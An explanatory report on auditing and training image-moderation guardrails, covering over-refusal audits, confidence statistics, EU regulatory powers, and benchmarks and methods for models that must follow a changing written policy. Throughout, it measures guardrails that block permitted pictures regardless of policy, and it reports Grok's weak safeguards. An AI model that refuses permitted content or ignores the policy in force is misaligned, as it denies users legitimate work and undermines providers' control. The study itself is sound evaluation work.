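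Each comparison should change only one thing. OpenAI applies teen limits when it is unsure of a user's age, so a new adult account in France and a three-year-old one in Canada might get different results for reasons unrelated to the country. Testers can compare new and old accounts separately, and test teen limits with the consent of the teenagers and their parents. Common Sense Media tested Grok through its mobile app, its website and its account on X, a sensible way to look for differences between products.

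The testers should send each request several times in fresh conversations, since image generators don't give the same result every time. They should send the requests in random order and within the same few days, in case the provider updates a filter. They should then record whether each request produced the picture they asked for, a tamer one or a refusal. The people who judge the pictures shouldn't know which account produced them.

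An audit like this can measure over-refusal without anyone trying to get around a filter, but it can't measure how often a tool produces child abuse images, because most outsiders have no legal way to test that. Even harmless testing may conflict with a provider's terms. SpaceXSI bans bots and "adversarial prompting", and only its official testers and people with its written consent may circumvent its safeguards. Sending ordinary requests by hand should be fine, but researchers who automate them risk losing their accounts.

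### How many requests are enough?

In an invented example, a tool refuses 30 of 300 harmless requests in Canada and 45 of the same 300 in France. The refusal rates are 10 and 15 percent. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of requests in each country, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is

$$r_2 - r_1 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n}+\frac{r_2(1-r_2)}{n}}.$$

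This gives a range of about −0.3 to 10.3 percentage points, so the tester can't rule out that the two countries get the same treatment. With 1,000 requests in each country and the same rates, the range narrows to between 2.1 and 7.9 points, which is good evidence of a real difference.

Sometimes a tester sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with 300 clean trials, set this chance to 5 percent:

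$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

A tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

Thirty prompts sent ten times each don't amount to 300 independent trials, because a filter that handles a prompt correctly once will probably do so again. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of times each prompt is sent and $\rho$ measures how similar the results for one prompt are. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 trials are equivalent to only about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. Adding new prompts is therefore usually more informative than repeating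 old ones.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, which isn't true when testers adapt each request to the result of the last one. If they stay with one unsuccessful idea, they may learn little more from 300 attempts than from the first few. If they learn something useful, their next attempt may be much more likely to succeed. The 1 percent limit therefore doesn't apply to a determined person who keeps learning, and providers shouldn't claim that it does.

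Small failure rates still matter for a popular tool. People make 4 billion images each week with OpenAI's tools. If one in 10,000 broke the rules, that would be 400,000 images a week, but an audit of 300 randomly chosen images would have a 97 percent chance of finding none.

### What can regulators demand?

National authorities in the EU can require a company to hand over the documents, technical specifications and data they need to judge whether a product is legal, so they don't have to infer everything from which requests a system refuses. These powers come from the EU's general rules on product safety checks, which also cover AI systems. They should let an authority ask for the test results behind a claim that a nudity filter is adequate.

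The AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Authorities can get full access to the documentation and the data used for training and testing. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Most image generators aren't high-risk systems, so these powers will rarely apply to them.

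The Commission can request documents about general-purpose models and run its own evaluations of them, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models, which commits it to identifying serious risks. Signatories report on those risks to the AI Office, so the Commission may know much more about Grok than the public does.

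Member states had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The delay matters most for small nudification apps, because the AI Office supervises most products from companies that build their own general-purpose models.

The Digital Services Act requires more disclosure and outside checking than the AI Act does, but only for platforms. A platform must explain to users why it removed a post, let them challenge the decision and publish indicators of how often its automated moderation makes mistakes. The largest platforms must also assess their risks every year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. X left Grok out of its annual risk reports, and the Commission now requires a special report on Grok's functions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). But as AI Forensics pointed out in January, the Act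 didn't cover Grok's own website and apps, where the most explicit images were. The Act's rules on removed posts also don't help users when a tool refuses to generate an image.

### Should providers keep their limits secret?

Providers have a fair argument that disclosing some details would help people get around their filters. If a company published its exact cut-offs and the prompts that had got past them, abusers would have a list of things to try. Even failure rates by category could show them which filter is weakest.

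A provider can publish a rule without revealing how its filter detects violations. A user who reads that a tool forbids bare breasts except in medical pictures learns what they can request, but not how to disguise a forbidden request. Average error rates reveal little that a persistent abuser couldn't discover by trying. Providers could also wait to describe a loophole until they have fixed it.

Providers can reasonably keep source code and training data secret because a competitor could copy them, but trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the number of prompts in a test. Regulators can examine the more sensitive material in private, since the AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets.

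Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that companies also fear criticism and liability. They respond that hiding a weakness doesn't remove it, and cite research finding that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. But the fear has some basis. Virginia and Oregon both accuse Grok's developer of misleading consumers about its safeguards, and a company that promises less has fewer statements to defend in court. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. If courts accept that claim, saying nothing will give companies much less protection.

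The case for publishing is strongest for the rules themselves, including how they differ by country and age, because people can't follow or challenge a rule they don't know. Providers should also publish a dated list of rule changes and report how often they block permitted images and how often they allow prohibited ones, with the number of tests behind each rate. They can reasonably keep their cut-offs and unused test prompts private, as long as a regulator or an independent auditor can see them.

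## Do image moderation models change their verdict when the policy changes?

Image moderation models often keep the same verdict on a picture when the policy changes. Song and colleagues published a benchmark for such changes, PolicyShiftBench, in July 2026. Of the models they hadn't trained themselves, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, but it judged a picture correctly under both policies only about half the time. Llama Guard 4, a guardrail that Meta offers to other companies, almost never did.

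### Why one label per picture is not enough

An ordinary safety benchmark is a set of pictures that people have labelled safe or unsafe under one policy. If that policy bans nudity, a model that always blocks nudity will get the same score as a model that follows the policy. Distinguishing the two requires testing them under a different policy.

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure to follow a policy change, because many pictures keep the same label under the new policy. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts needed a different label. A model that was perfect under the old policy and ignored the change would still label 80 percent of the posts correctly.

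A guardrail can also do very well on the policy it was trained on and badly on others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested QwenGuard-7B, which was trained on one fixed policy. On the benchmark for that policy, it scored 84.6, against 57.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size that reads pictures and text. Under five unfamiliar policies, QwenGuard scored 32.8 and the general model scored 48.7. QwenGuard had also become worse at following ordinary instructions. Asked how many cars were approaching in a street photograph, it replied with a safety assessment.

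### The same pictures under five policies

The five unfamiliar policies come from SafeEditBench, a set of 62 pairs of pictures that Piao and colleagues released in March 2026. The researchers made each pair by having Google's Nano Banana change only the offending part of an unsafe picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. A model therefore has to detect that detail and can't rely on the general look of the scene.

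Google's Gemini wrote the policies, and human annotators labelled every picture under each one. The most permissive policy, L1, allows almost anything short of threats, harassment or fraud, and none of the pictures breaks it. Under L1, a picture of self-harm is safe, although most people would want a filter to catch it. The strictest policy, L5, forbids even a kiss, so a photograph of a couple embracing is unsafe even though most people would call it harmless. 59 percent of the pictures break L5.

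The table gives F1 as a percentage, except under L1, where there is nothing to catch and the researchers used accuracy.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49 | 17 | 32 | 66 | 65 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

A model that passes every picture is always right under L1, the most permissive policy, so Llama Guard's perfect score there doesn't show that it understood the policy. It scored zero under three of the other policies because it caught nothing. GLM-4V-9B made the opposite mistake and flagged every picture under L1.

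GLM-4V-9B's 73 under L5 isn't impressive either. If a share $p$ of the pictures is unsafe, a model that flags all of them has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With $p = 0.59$ this comes to 0.74, slightly more than GLM-4V-9B achieved.

Piao and colleagues think models do badly under extreme policies because those policies conflict with what the models learned to classify as safe. That is probably part of the explanation, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70 under the extreme L5 and only 37 under L3, which the researchers consider close to ordinary social norms. Differences in the share of unsafe pictures probably explain much of the pattern. A good test of policy-following needs a score that a model can't raise by always giving the same answer.

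### How PolicyShiftBench labels a picture

PolicyShiftBench has 2,000 cases made from 265 pictures. Each picture appears with seven or eight different prompts on average, and for 262 of them the right verdict is "block" with some prompts and "pass" with others. The 28 policies fall into seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods such as drugs and alcohol, brands and copyrighted characters, cultural and religious taboos, private information, and text in the picture. Every prompt contains one policy from each category, and the model should block the picture if any of the seven forbids it.

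Three AI models record the facts about each picture by answering 53 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains beef or a number plate, and the majority answer counts. A fixed rule for each policy then gives the verdict. These are two of the cultural rules:

- *Halal or kosher:* block if the picture shows pork or alcohol.
- *Indian:* block if it shows beef, an offensive gesture or a taboo act, such as pointing the soles of one's feet at someone.

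Two more cultural policies make useful comparisons. The Western one blocks only offensive gestures, and the one for global brands blocks anything that might offend any of these groups. Assuming that the other six policies in the prompt allow the picture, the rules give these verdicts:

| Picture | Western | Halal or kosher | Indian | Global brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steak | Pass | Pass | Block | Block |
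| A glass of wine | Pass | Block | Pass | Block |
| A steak with a glass of wine | Pass | Block | Block | Block |

When a provider replaces the halal or kosher policy with the Indian one, the correct verdict on the steak changes from "pass" to "block", which is called a policy flip. The verdict on the wine changes from "block" to "pass", and the verdict on the steak with wine stays the same. A model that relied on a general sense of danger would pass all three pictures under either policy, since a steak is not generally regarded as unsafe content.

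### The Policy Shift Score

Song and colleagues measure how well a model handles flips with the Policy Shift Score, or PSS. They first put all cases with the same picture and the same target category into a group. Within a group, any two cases with different right verdicts form a flip pair. The model gets credit for a pair only if it is right on both sides. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups with at least one flip pair, $F_g$ is the number of flip pairs in group $g$, and $C_g$ is the number of those pairs the model gets entirely right, then

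$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{C_g}{F_g}.$$

Suppose a model judges the steak image under the halal or kosher policy, the Indian policy and a Japanese policy that blocks tattoos and breaches of etiquette. Only the Indian policy blocks the steak, so the group has two flip pairs, each pairing the Indian policy with one of the others. The model scores 1 if it blocks the steak only under the Indian policy, ½ if it also blocks it under the Japanese policy, and 0 if it always blocks or always passes it.

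The score ranges from 0 to 100. It is averaged over groups, so a picture with many policies doesn't count for more than a picture with two.

A model that guessed at random would get both cases in a pair right a quarter of the time and score about 25. A lower score usually means that the model gives the same verdict whatever the policy.

### How well do untrained models do?

Song and colleagues tested general models and specialised guardrails, none of them trained on this benchmark. The first two rows of the table are calculated baselines. Half of the cases call for "block", so blocking everything gives an F1 of 67.

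| | Accuracy (%) | F1 | PSS | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 50 | 67 | 0 | – |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 |
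| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – | – |

A provider that compared only F1 would choose the guardrail GuardReasoner-VL-3B over GPT-5.4. But the guardrail handled only about 3 percent of the flips correctly, compared with 45 percent for GPT-5.4. Its higher F1 came mainly from blocking many pictures, and its accuracy was barely above chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 57 percent of the single cases right but did worse than random guessing on flips, where the correct verdict changes with the policy. A model gets this combination of results by giving each picture the same verdict under both policies, which is right under one and wrong under the other.

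Larger models tend to do better. Qwen2.5-VL scores 4.8 with 7 billion parameters and 27.4 with 72 billion. But PolicyShiftGuard, a small model that Song and colleagues trained for the task, beat every model in the table.

One policy in the benchmark reverses the usual privacy filter. It is for a web page where bank customers upload identity documents, so it allows pictures of passports and bank cards and blocks everything else, including selfies and landscapes. Gemini 3 Flash got 92 percent of these cases right, GPT-5.4 got 51 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 17 percent. A model that had learned to treat passports as risky and landscapes as harmless would do very badly on this policy.

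Song and colleagues also conclude that many models find nudity and violence easier to judge than brands, private information or text. This is plausible, because a brand rule may depend on a small logo, but their accuracy figures for single categories are weak evidence. Qwen3.5-0.8B blocked almost nothing, yet it scored 100 percent on brands and on text in one half of the benchmark, so the correct answer in nearly all of those cases must have been "pass".

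The researchers didn't calculate a PSS for people, but if people's mistakes were independent, their 89 percent accuracy would correspond to a PSS of about 79. Reviewers judged only 95 percent of the benchmark's labels to be reasonable, and a flip pair depends on two labels, so even a perfect model might not score much above 90.

With only 265 pictures, the five-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Llama Guard 4 is too large for that. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. Nobody seems to have published scores for them on PolicyShiftBench, so the table probably understates what the best models can do now.

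### Is it worth letting a model reason first?

Some models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Doing so raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's PSS from 18.6 to 29.8 and its accuracy from 60 to 67 percent, but it also raised the time per image from 0.12 to 13 seconds. Checking the 4 billion images a week that people make with OpenAI's tools would mean running about 800 checks at any moment at 0.12 seconds per image, and about 87,000 at 13 seconds.

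The smaller Qwen3.5-4B gained even more, from 4.4 to 17.8, but it needed 20 seconds per picture and still did worse than a coin flip. Its F1 fell from 47 to 32, probably because it blocked fewer pictures. Judged by F1 alone, reasoning would seem to have made the model worse. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a guardrail trained to reason, took 3.3 seconds per picture and scored only 10.5, so a written explanation doesn't guarantee that a model has applied the policy.

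One compromise is to reason only about difficult pictures. *SingGuard* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a guardrail that gives a quick verdict, then goes through the policy rule by rule only if it isn't confident enough. If a tenth of the pictures needed the 13 seconds and the rest took 0.12 seconds, the average would be about 1.4 seconds.

A model can be confident for the wrong reason. A guardrail that has always blocked nudity may flag a photograph of a breast examination with high confidence, and so skip the slow check that would apply the medical exception. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring the slow check whenever a rule is new or contains an exception, whatever the model's confidence.

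The team also tested changing rules with 2,000 cases of its own, in which some of the added rules apply to the content and others are distractions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without special training, got 65 percent right, so such models struggle on tests other than PolicyShiftBench too.

### Which step goes wrong?

A model can reach a wrong verdict because it missed something in the picture or because it misapplied the rules, and the verdict alone doesn't show which happened. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two errors separately. It breaks published policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 simple rules and 92 relations between rules. It uses 2,166 cases, each a picture with some text, about nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury.

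The relations between rules fall into four types. One rule can override another, as when a ban on depicting sexual violence has an exception for posts that condemn it. A rule can be a precondition for another, as when the ban applies only if the post celebrates the violence. A rule can also change how strict another is, for example by allowing a picture with a warning label. Finally, two rules can be independent.

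The table shows the best score among the ten models at each step. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common answer.

| Step | Best model | Score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply to the case | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the rules affect each other | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
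| Judge whether there is enough information to decide | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the audience and purpose are known | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |

Lu, Wang and colleagues call the relations between rules the main bottleneck. That is true of the smaller models, none of which scored above 37 on relations, but less clear for the large ones. Gemini 3.1 scored 64.8 on relations but only 38.6 on judging whether it had enough information, which was also GPT-5.4's weakest area.

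LLaVAGuard-7B, a specialised guardrail, had the most uneven results. It scored 83.7 on rules about what a picture shows, higher than any other model. It scored 35.9 on rules about purpose, such as whether a post is meant to warn people, and zero on recognising that one rule overrides another. In a hospital, it would be very good at spotting nudity but couldn't be relied on to apply the exception for medicine.

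The step about missing information matters a lot for image generators, which often have only a prompt. More than half of the cases in RuleSafe-VL can't be decided without knowing who will see the picture or what it is for. A model that recognised such a case could ask the user or pass it to a person. Listing the relevant rules and relations for the models raised scores by at most 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got 3.8 points worse. Prompting the models to think about separate conditions helped even less and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 4.4 points.

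The last step resembles a policy flip, but it changes the audience or purpose instead of the policy. For example, the researchers told the models that a picture was for children or that its purpose was medical. The model that most often got every version of a case right, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so for only 35 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the human experts. A model that is usually right about a picture in one setting may therefore be wrong about it in another.

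### How close are these tests to real rules?

Few of the policies in PolicyShiftBench concern a particular place. The cultural ones deal with food, alcohol, tattoos and manners, and another is for regions where cannabis is legal. None covers insults to a king or disputed borders. The halal or kosher policy also crudely combines two sets of rules that differ, since Jewish dietary law permits kosher wine. The test is still valid because it measures only whether a model follows the rule as written, but a provider couldn't use this policy for real customers.

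None of the 53 questions is about whether a real person consented to the image, so the benchmark can't test the central condition of the EU ban on non-consensual intimate images.

The policies are mostly short, structured and in English. A company that serves Thailand or Germany may have to work from long legal texts in other languages, and models could do worse with those. Song and colleagues used only still images, so their results don't show how models would handle a video in which a harmless scene turns violent, or a conversation in which a user changes a picture step by step.

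The labels also depend partly on AI models. In PolicyShiftBench, the three annotating models all agreed on 97.5 percent of their answers, but most of the questions are easy for most pictures, such as whether a photo of a steak shows a number plate. Agreement may be much lower on the questions that decide many flips, such as whether a nude is art. The models may also share mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

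For RuleSafe-VL, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each gave two provisional judgments on every case. Experts reviewed every case with a disagreement but audited only 300 of the unanimous ones. This could favour Claude Opus 4.6, which was also among the models tested, but its scores are so far below the experts' that any advantage can't have been large.

Results from real posts suggest that artificial policies aren't the only reason for the low scores. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. On randomly chosen posts, general models reached an F1 of 0.60, which is well above the 0.22 of Bluesky's own moderation system but still far from reliable. At their best, models given written rules did about as well as models given examples of earlier decisions. Replacing the rules with examples therefore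 probably won't be enough to fix a guardrail that ignores its policy.

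## How can a moderation model be trained to follow the policy in force?

Researchers have had more success training guardrails on varied policies than on a single provider's policy, especially when they show the model the same picture under one policy that blocks it and another that allows it. A model trained on only one policy often applies that policy even when given a different one. A provider can also have a model output only facts about the picture and use ordinary code to apply the rule, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

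### What goes wrong with a single policy

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust an existing model until it reproduces the right answers to a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for good answers that it generates itself. Piao and colleagues trained the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in both ways, each time under only one of their five policies, and tested the results under all five. The scores are F1, except under L1, where they are accuracy.

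| Training | L1 (most permissive) | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning under L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning under L1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning under L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning under L5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

Every test picture is safe under L1. After fine-tuning under that policy, the model called every picture safe under all five.

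The model fine-tuned under L5 did badly under the two most lenient policies, L1 and L2, but the untrained model had been nearly as bad. Fine-tuning lowered the score by about 7 points under L1 and 1 under L2, though Piao and colleagues describe the result as a severe drop.

Reinforcement learning changed the scores much less. The researchers conclude that it reduces overfitting, but it may have taught the model very little. A model rewarded under L1 could earn every reward by always answering "safe", yet its L1 score rose only from 47 to 50.

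### SafeGuard-VL: describe first, judge later

Piao and colleagues' own method, SafeGuard-VL, teaches a model what unsafe pictures contain before giving it any verdicts or rules about them. They collected about 100,000 unsafe pictures from the internet and had Qwen2.5-VL describe them. Its descriptions tended to leave out the sexual or violent details, so they used Google's Gemma, a more permissive model, to add them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the fuller descriptions.

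They write that Gemma was only supposed to add details and leave the neutral parts alone, but their published prompt also includes an instruction to delete or ignore anything unrelated to the harm, such as scenery. This could train a model to ignore the museum around a weapon, which it would need to recognize to apply a policy with an exception for museums.

The second stage uses a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. (The "policy" in this name is the model's way of choosing answers, not a content policy.) The model receives a picture with a written policy and produces several answers. In the simplest version of the reward, answer $i$ earns $r_i = 1$ if its verdict is right under that policy and $r_i = 0$ otherwise. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group:

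$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

$\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If six of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75, so each right answer has an $A_i$ of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference in reward for the model to learn from. This may be why reinforcement learning under L1 had so little effect. A model that is highly confident a picture of self-harm is unsafe may never answer "safe", so training never rewards that answer.

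The table shows how much each stage contributed. UnsafeBench is a public set of real and AI-generated pictures, and general ability is the average score on four tests of ordinary visual questions.

| Version | UnsafeBench (F1) | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.7 | 56.9 |
| First stage, without the restored details | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| First stage | 67.0 | 53.4 |
| Both stages | 72.2 | 53.1 |
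| Reinforcement learning only | 62.4 | 57.0 |

Training the model to describe unsafe pictures produced most of the gain, and reinforcement learning added another 5 points. The full version lost about 4 points of general ability, which matters little for a model that only has to moderate pictures.

But Piao and colleagues used a single policy for all of UnsafeBench, so these gains show the model got better at detecting unsafe pictures, not at following a new rule. On their own benchmark with five policies, the version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 45.6, slightly below the untrained model's 48.7. Training it on edited pairs of safe and unsafe pictures raised the score to 49.4. Piao and colleagues report no score on that benchmark for the full version.

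### Why did reinforcement learning fail on policy flips?

Song and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning version on PolicyShiftBench. Its Policy Shift Score was 4.0, lower than the untrained model's 4.8, although its F1 rose from 20.6 to 51.0. Training had therefore mainly taught the model to block more pictures, whatever the policy allowed.

The most likely reason is that its training data rarely required it to use the policy. Piao and colleagues reused the training set of LlavaGuard, an older guardrail with nine fixed categories of harm, where a policy can exempt a category but not add one. If the verdict most people would give is also right under the stated policy in 900 of 1,000 training cases, a model can get 90 percent of the rewards by giving that verdict and ignoring the policy. The reward also scores each case separately, so it never compares two verdicts on the same picture.

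Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the main problem. Song and colleagues also used it in one version of their own model, after supervised training on varied policies. The supervised training alone brought the model to about 51 on policy shifts, and adding reinforcement learning brought it to about 52. Nearly all of the score therefore came from training on varied policies, and reinforcement learning made little difference.

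The 4.0 also comes from a version that skipped the description stage. The full SafeGuard-VL might do better, but learning to describe a wound in detail doesn't teach a model when a policy allows images of wounds.

### PolicyShiftGuard: the same picture under two policies

Song and colleagues' PolicyShiftGuard is also built on Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its first training stage uses 3,000 examples, half of which the model should block. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each content category. The researchers shuffle the policies' order and ID numbers, and update the number in the correct answer to match, so the model can't learn a shortcut such as "nudity is always number 01" and has to find the relevant rule in the text.

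Shuffling raised the 7B model's average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9, but its shift score on unfamiliar policies fell by 9.7 points. A model can find the nudity rule anywhere in the prompt and still block every nude, including those the rule allows.

The second stage addresses this with 1,908 boundary pairs, each showing one picture under a policy that blocks it and under another that allows it. For example, a photograph of a breast examination might appear under a strict family policy and a medical policy. The model can't predict the answer from the picture alone, because the same picture is labeled "block" under one policy and "pass" under the other.

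The researchers added a pair loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\left(0,\; m - (s_{\text{block}} - s_{\text{allow}})\right)$$

Each $s$ is the model's score for the answer that the picture breaks the policy. The score is $s_{\text{block}}$ when the model is given the policy that blocks the picture, and $s_{\text{allow}}$ when it is given the one that allows the same picture. The margin $m$ is how much higher $s_{\text{block}}$ should be than $s_{\text{allow}}$.

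In this invented example, $m$ is 1 and the model blocks the breast examination if its score is above 0.

| What the model does | Score under the family policy | Score under the medical policy | Difference | Pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the policy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reacts a little | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reacts the wrong way | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gets both right | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
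| Reacts strongly but blocks both | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A model that ignores the policy pays a penalty of $m$ on every pair, however good it is at recognising nudity. But in the last row the penalty is zero even though the model wrongly blocks the picture under the medical policy. The pair loss only compares the two scores, so the researchers combine it with three other terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_l\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_p\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_w\mathcal{L}_{\text{cat}}$$

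$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ trains the exact wording of the answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ pushes the right verdict above the wrong one within each prompt, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cat}}$ trains the number of the violated category. The $\lambda$ values weight the last three terms, and moderate changes to these weights made little difference.

Without the pair loss, the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. It had been 72.9 before the second stage, so training on more examples without the pair loss made the model worse. This is surprising, because the balanced pairs should already have discouraged the model from judging by the picture alone. Song and colleagues don't explain the drop.

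The full second stage raised the shift score on unfamiliar policies from 57.5 after the first stage to 70.4, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. That trade-off suits a provider that expects its rules to change, but not one with a short, stable list of policies. The second stage took only 41 minutes on four A100 processors, so a company could repeat it with its own policies.

### How well does PolicyShiftGuard handle new policies?

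Half of PolicyShiftBench uses policies from the model's first training stage, and the other half uses policies that the researchers held out of training.

| | Accuracy, familiar policies (%) | Accuracy, held-out policies (%) | Average F1 | Average shift score | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.27 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 |
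| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 |

On average, PolicyShiftGuard beats Gemini 3 Flash and is more than 30 times as fast. But its accuracy is 16 points lower on the half of the 28 policies held out of its training, where Gemini does better. Gemini had no special training on any of the policies.

Gemini's lead comes from a single policy, the reversed privacy rule for a bank's upload page. PolicyShiftGuard got 15.3 percent of that policy's 150 cases right, while Gemini got 92 percent. On the other 850 held-out cases, PolicyShiftGuard got about 80 percent right and Gemini about 76 percent.

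Every policy in PolicyShiftGuard's training blocks pictures that contain a particular feature, sometimes with an exception, but the bank's rule blocks pictures that lack an identity document or bank card. The model has apparently learned to look for a feature and check whether the policy forbids it, which fails when the rule lists what is allowed. A children's app that permits only cartoon animals would have the same kind of rule, so its developer should test PolicyShiftGuard before relying on it.

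The shift score doesn't show this weakness because the held-out half has only one privacy policy, so it contains few or no cases where a change of privacy policy reverses the verdict. A provider comparing guardrails should look at accuracy for each policy as well as the overall shift score.

There is also good evidence that the training helps outside Song and colleagues' benchmark. On Piao and colleagues' five policies, which are longer and written in a different style, PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model.

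Such transfer isn't guaranteed, though. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guardrail whose developers added written policies to its training data. Its score on a benchmark with similar policies rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but it barely improved on two others.

### SafeVision: new categories from a written description

Boundary pairs require pictures, which are hard to collect for some kinds of content and illegal to possess for others. *SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that can take on a new category from text alone. The provider writes a definition, which a language model converts into a standard format. The provider then adds a few examples, each describing an imagined picture and giving the right verdict and the reason for it. SafeVision receives the definition and examples along with the real picture it is checking, and needs no retraining.

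The researchers tested SafeVision on eight categories outside its list: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. With four written examples for each model, the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-4o and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. But most of these categories weren't really new to SafeVision, because its training category for weapons and substance abuse already included alcohol, drugs and guns, and other training categories mentioned bullying and fires. Gambling and cults are better tests of whether it can learn from a definition.

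SafeVision also got 91.3 percent of verdicts right on the researchers' harder benchmark, against 75.8 percent for GPT-4o. The benchmark's 15 categories include identity cards and rude gestures, which differ more from the categories SafeVision was trained on. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones might match SafeVision.

The 8B model improved with up to four examples and got worse with many more, perhaps because it began to match pictures to the examples instead of the definition. The 2B model kept using its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones. A provider that chooses a small model for speed may therefore be unable to change the rules through the prompt.

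Some of SafeVision's flexibility comes from the variety of its training questions. In a small trial, a model trained only to give a verdict and explanation under a policy reached 62.7 percent accuracy, compared with 80.4 percent when it was trained on six kinds of questions about each picture. In one kind, which resembles half of a boundary pair, the researchers delete the relevant category from the policy, and the model must decline to apply that category.

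SafeVision can also explain its verdicts, which creates a problem in training. If an answer has 2 words of verdict and 40 of explanation, and every word counts equally, the verdict makes up less than 5 percent of what the model learns from. Xu and colleagues therefore give the critical words more weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t M_t L_t}{\sum_t M_t}$$

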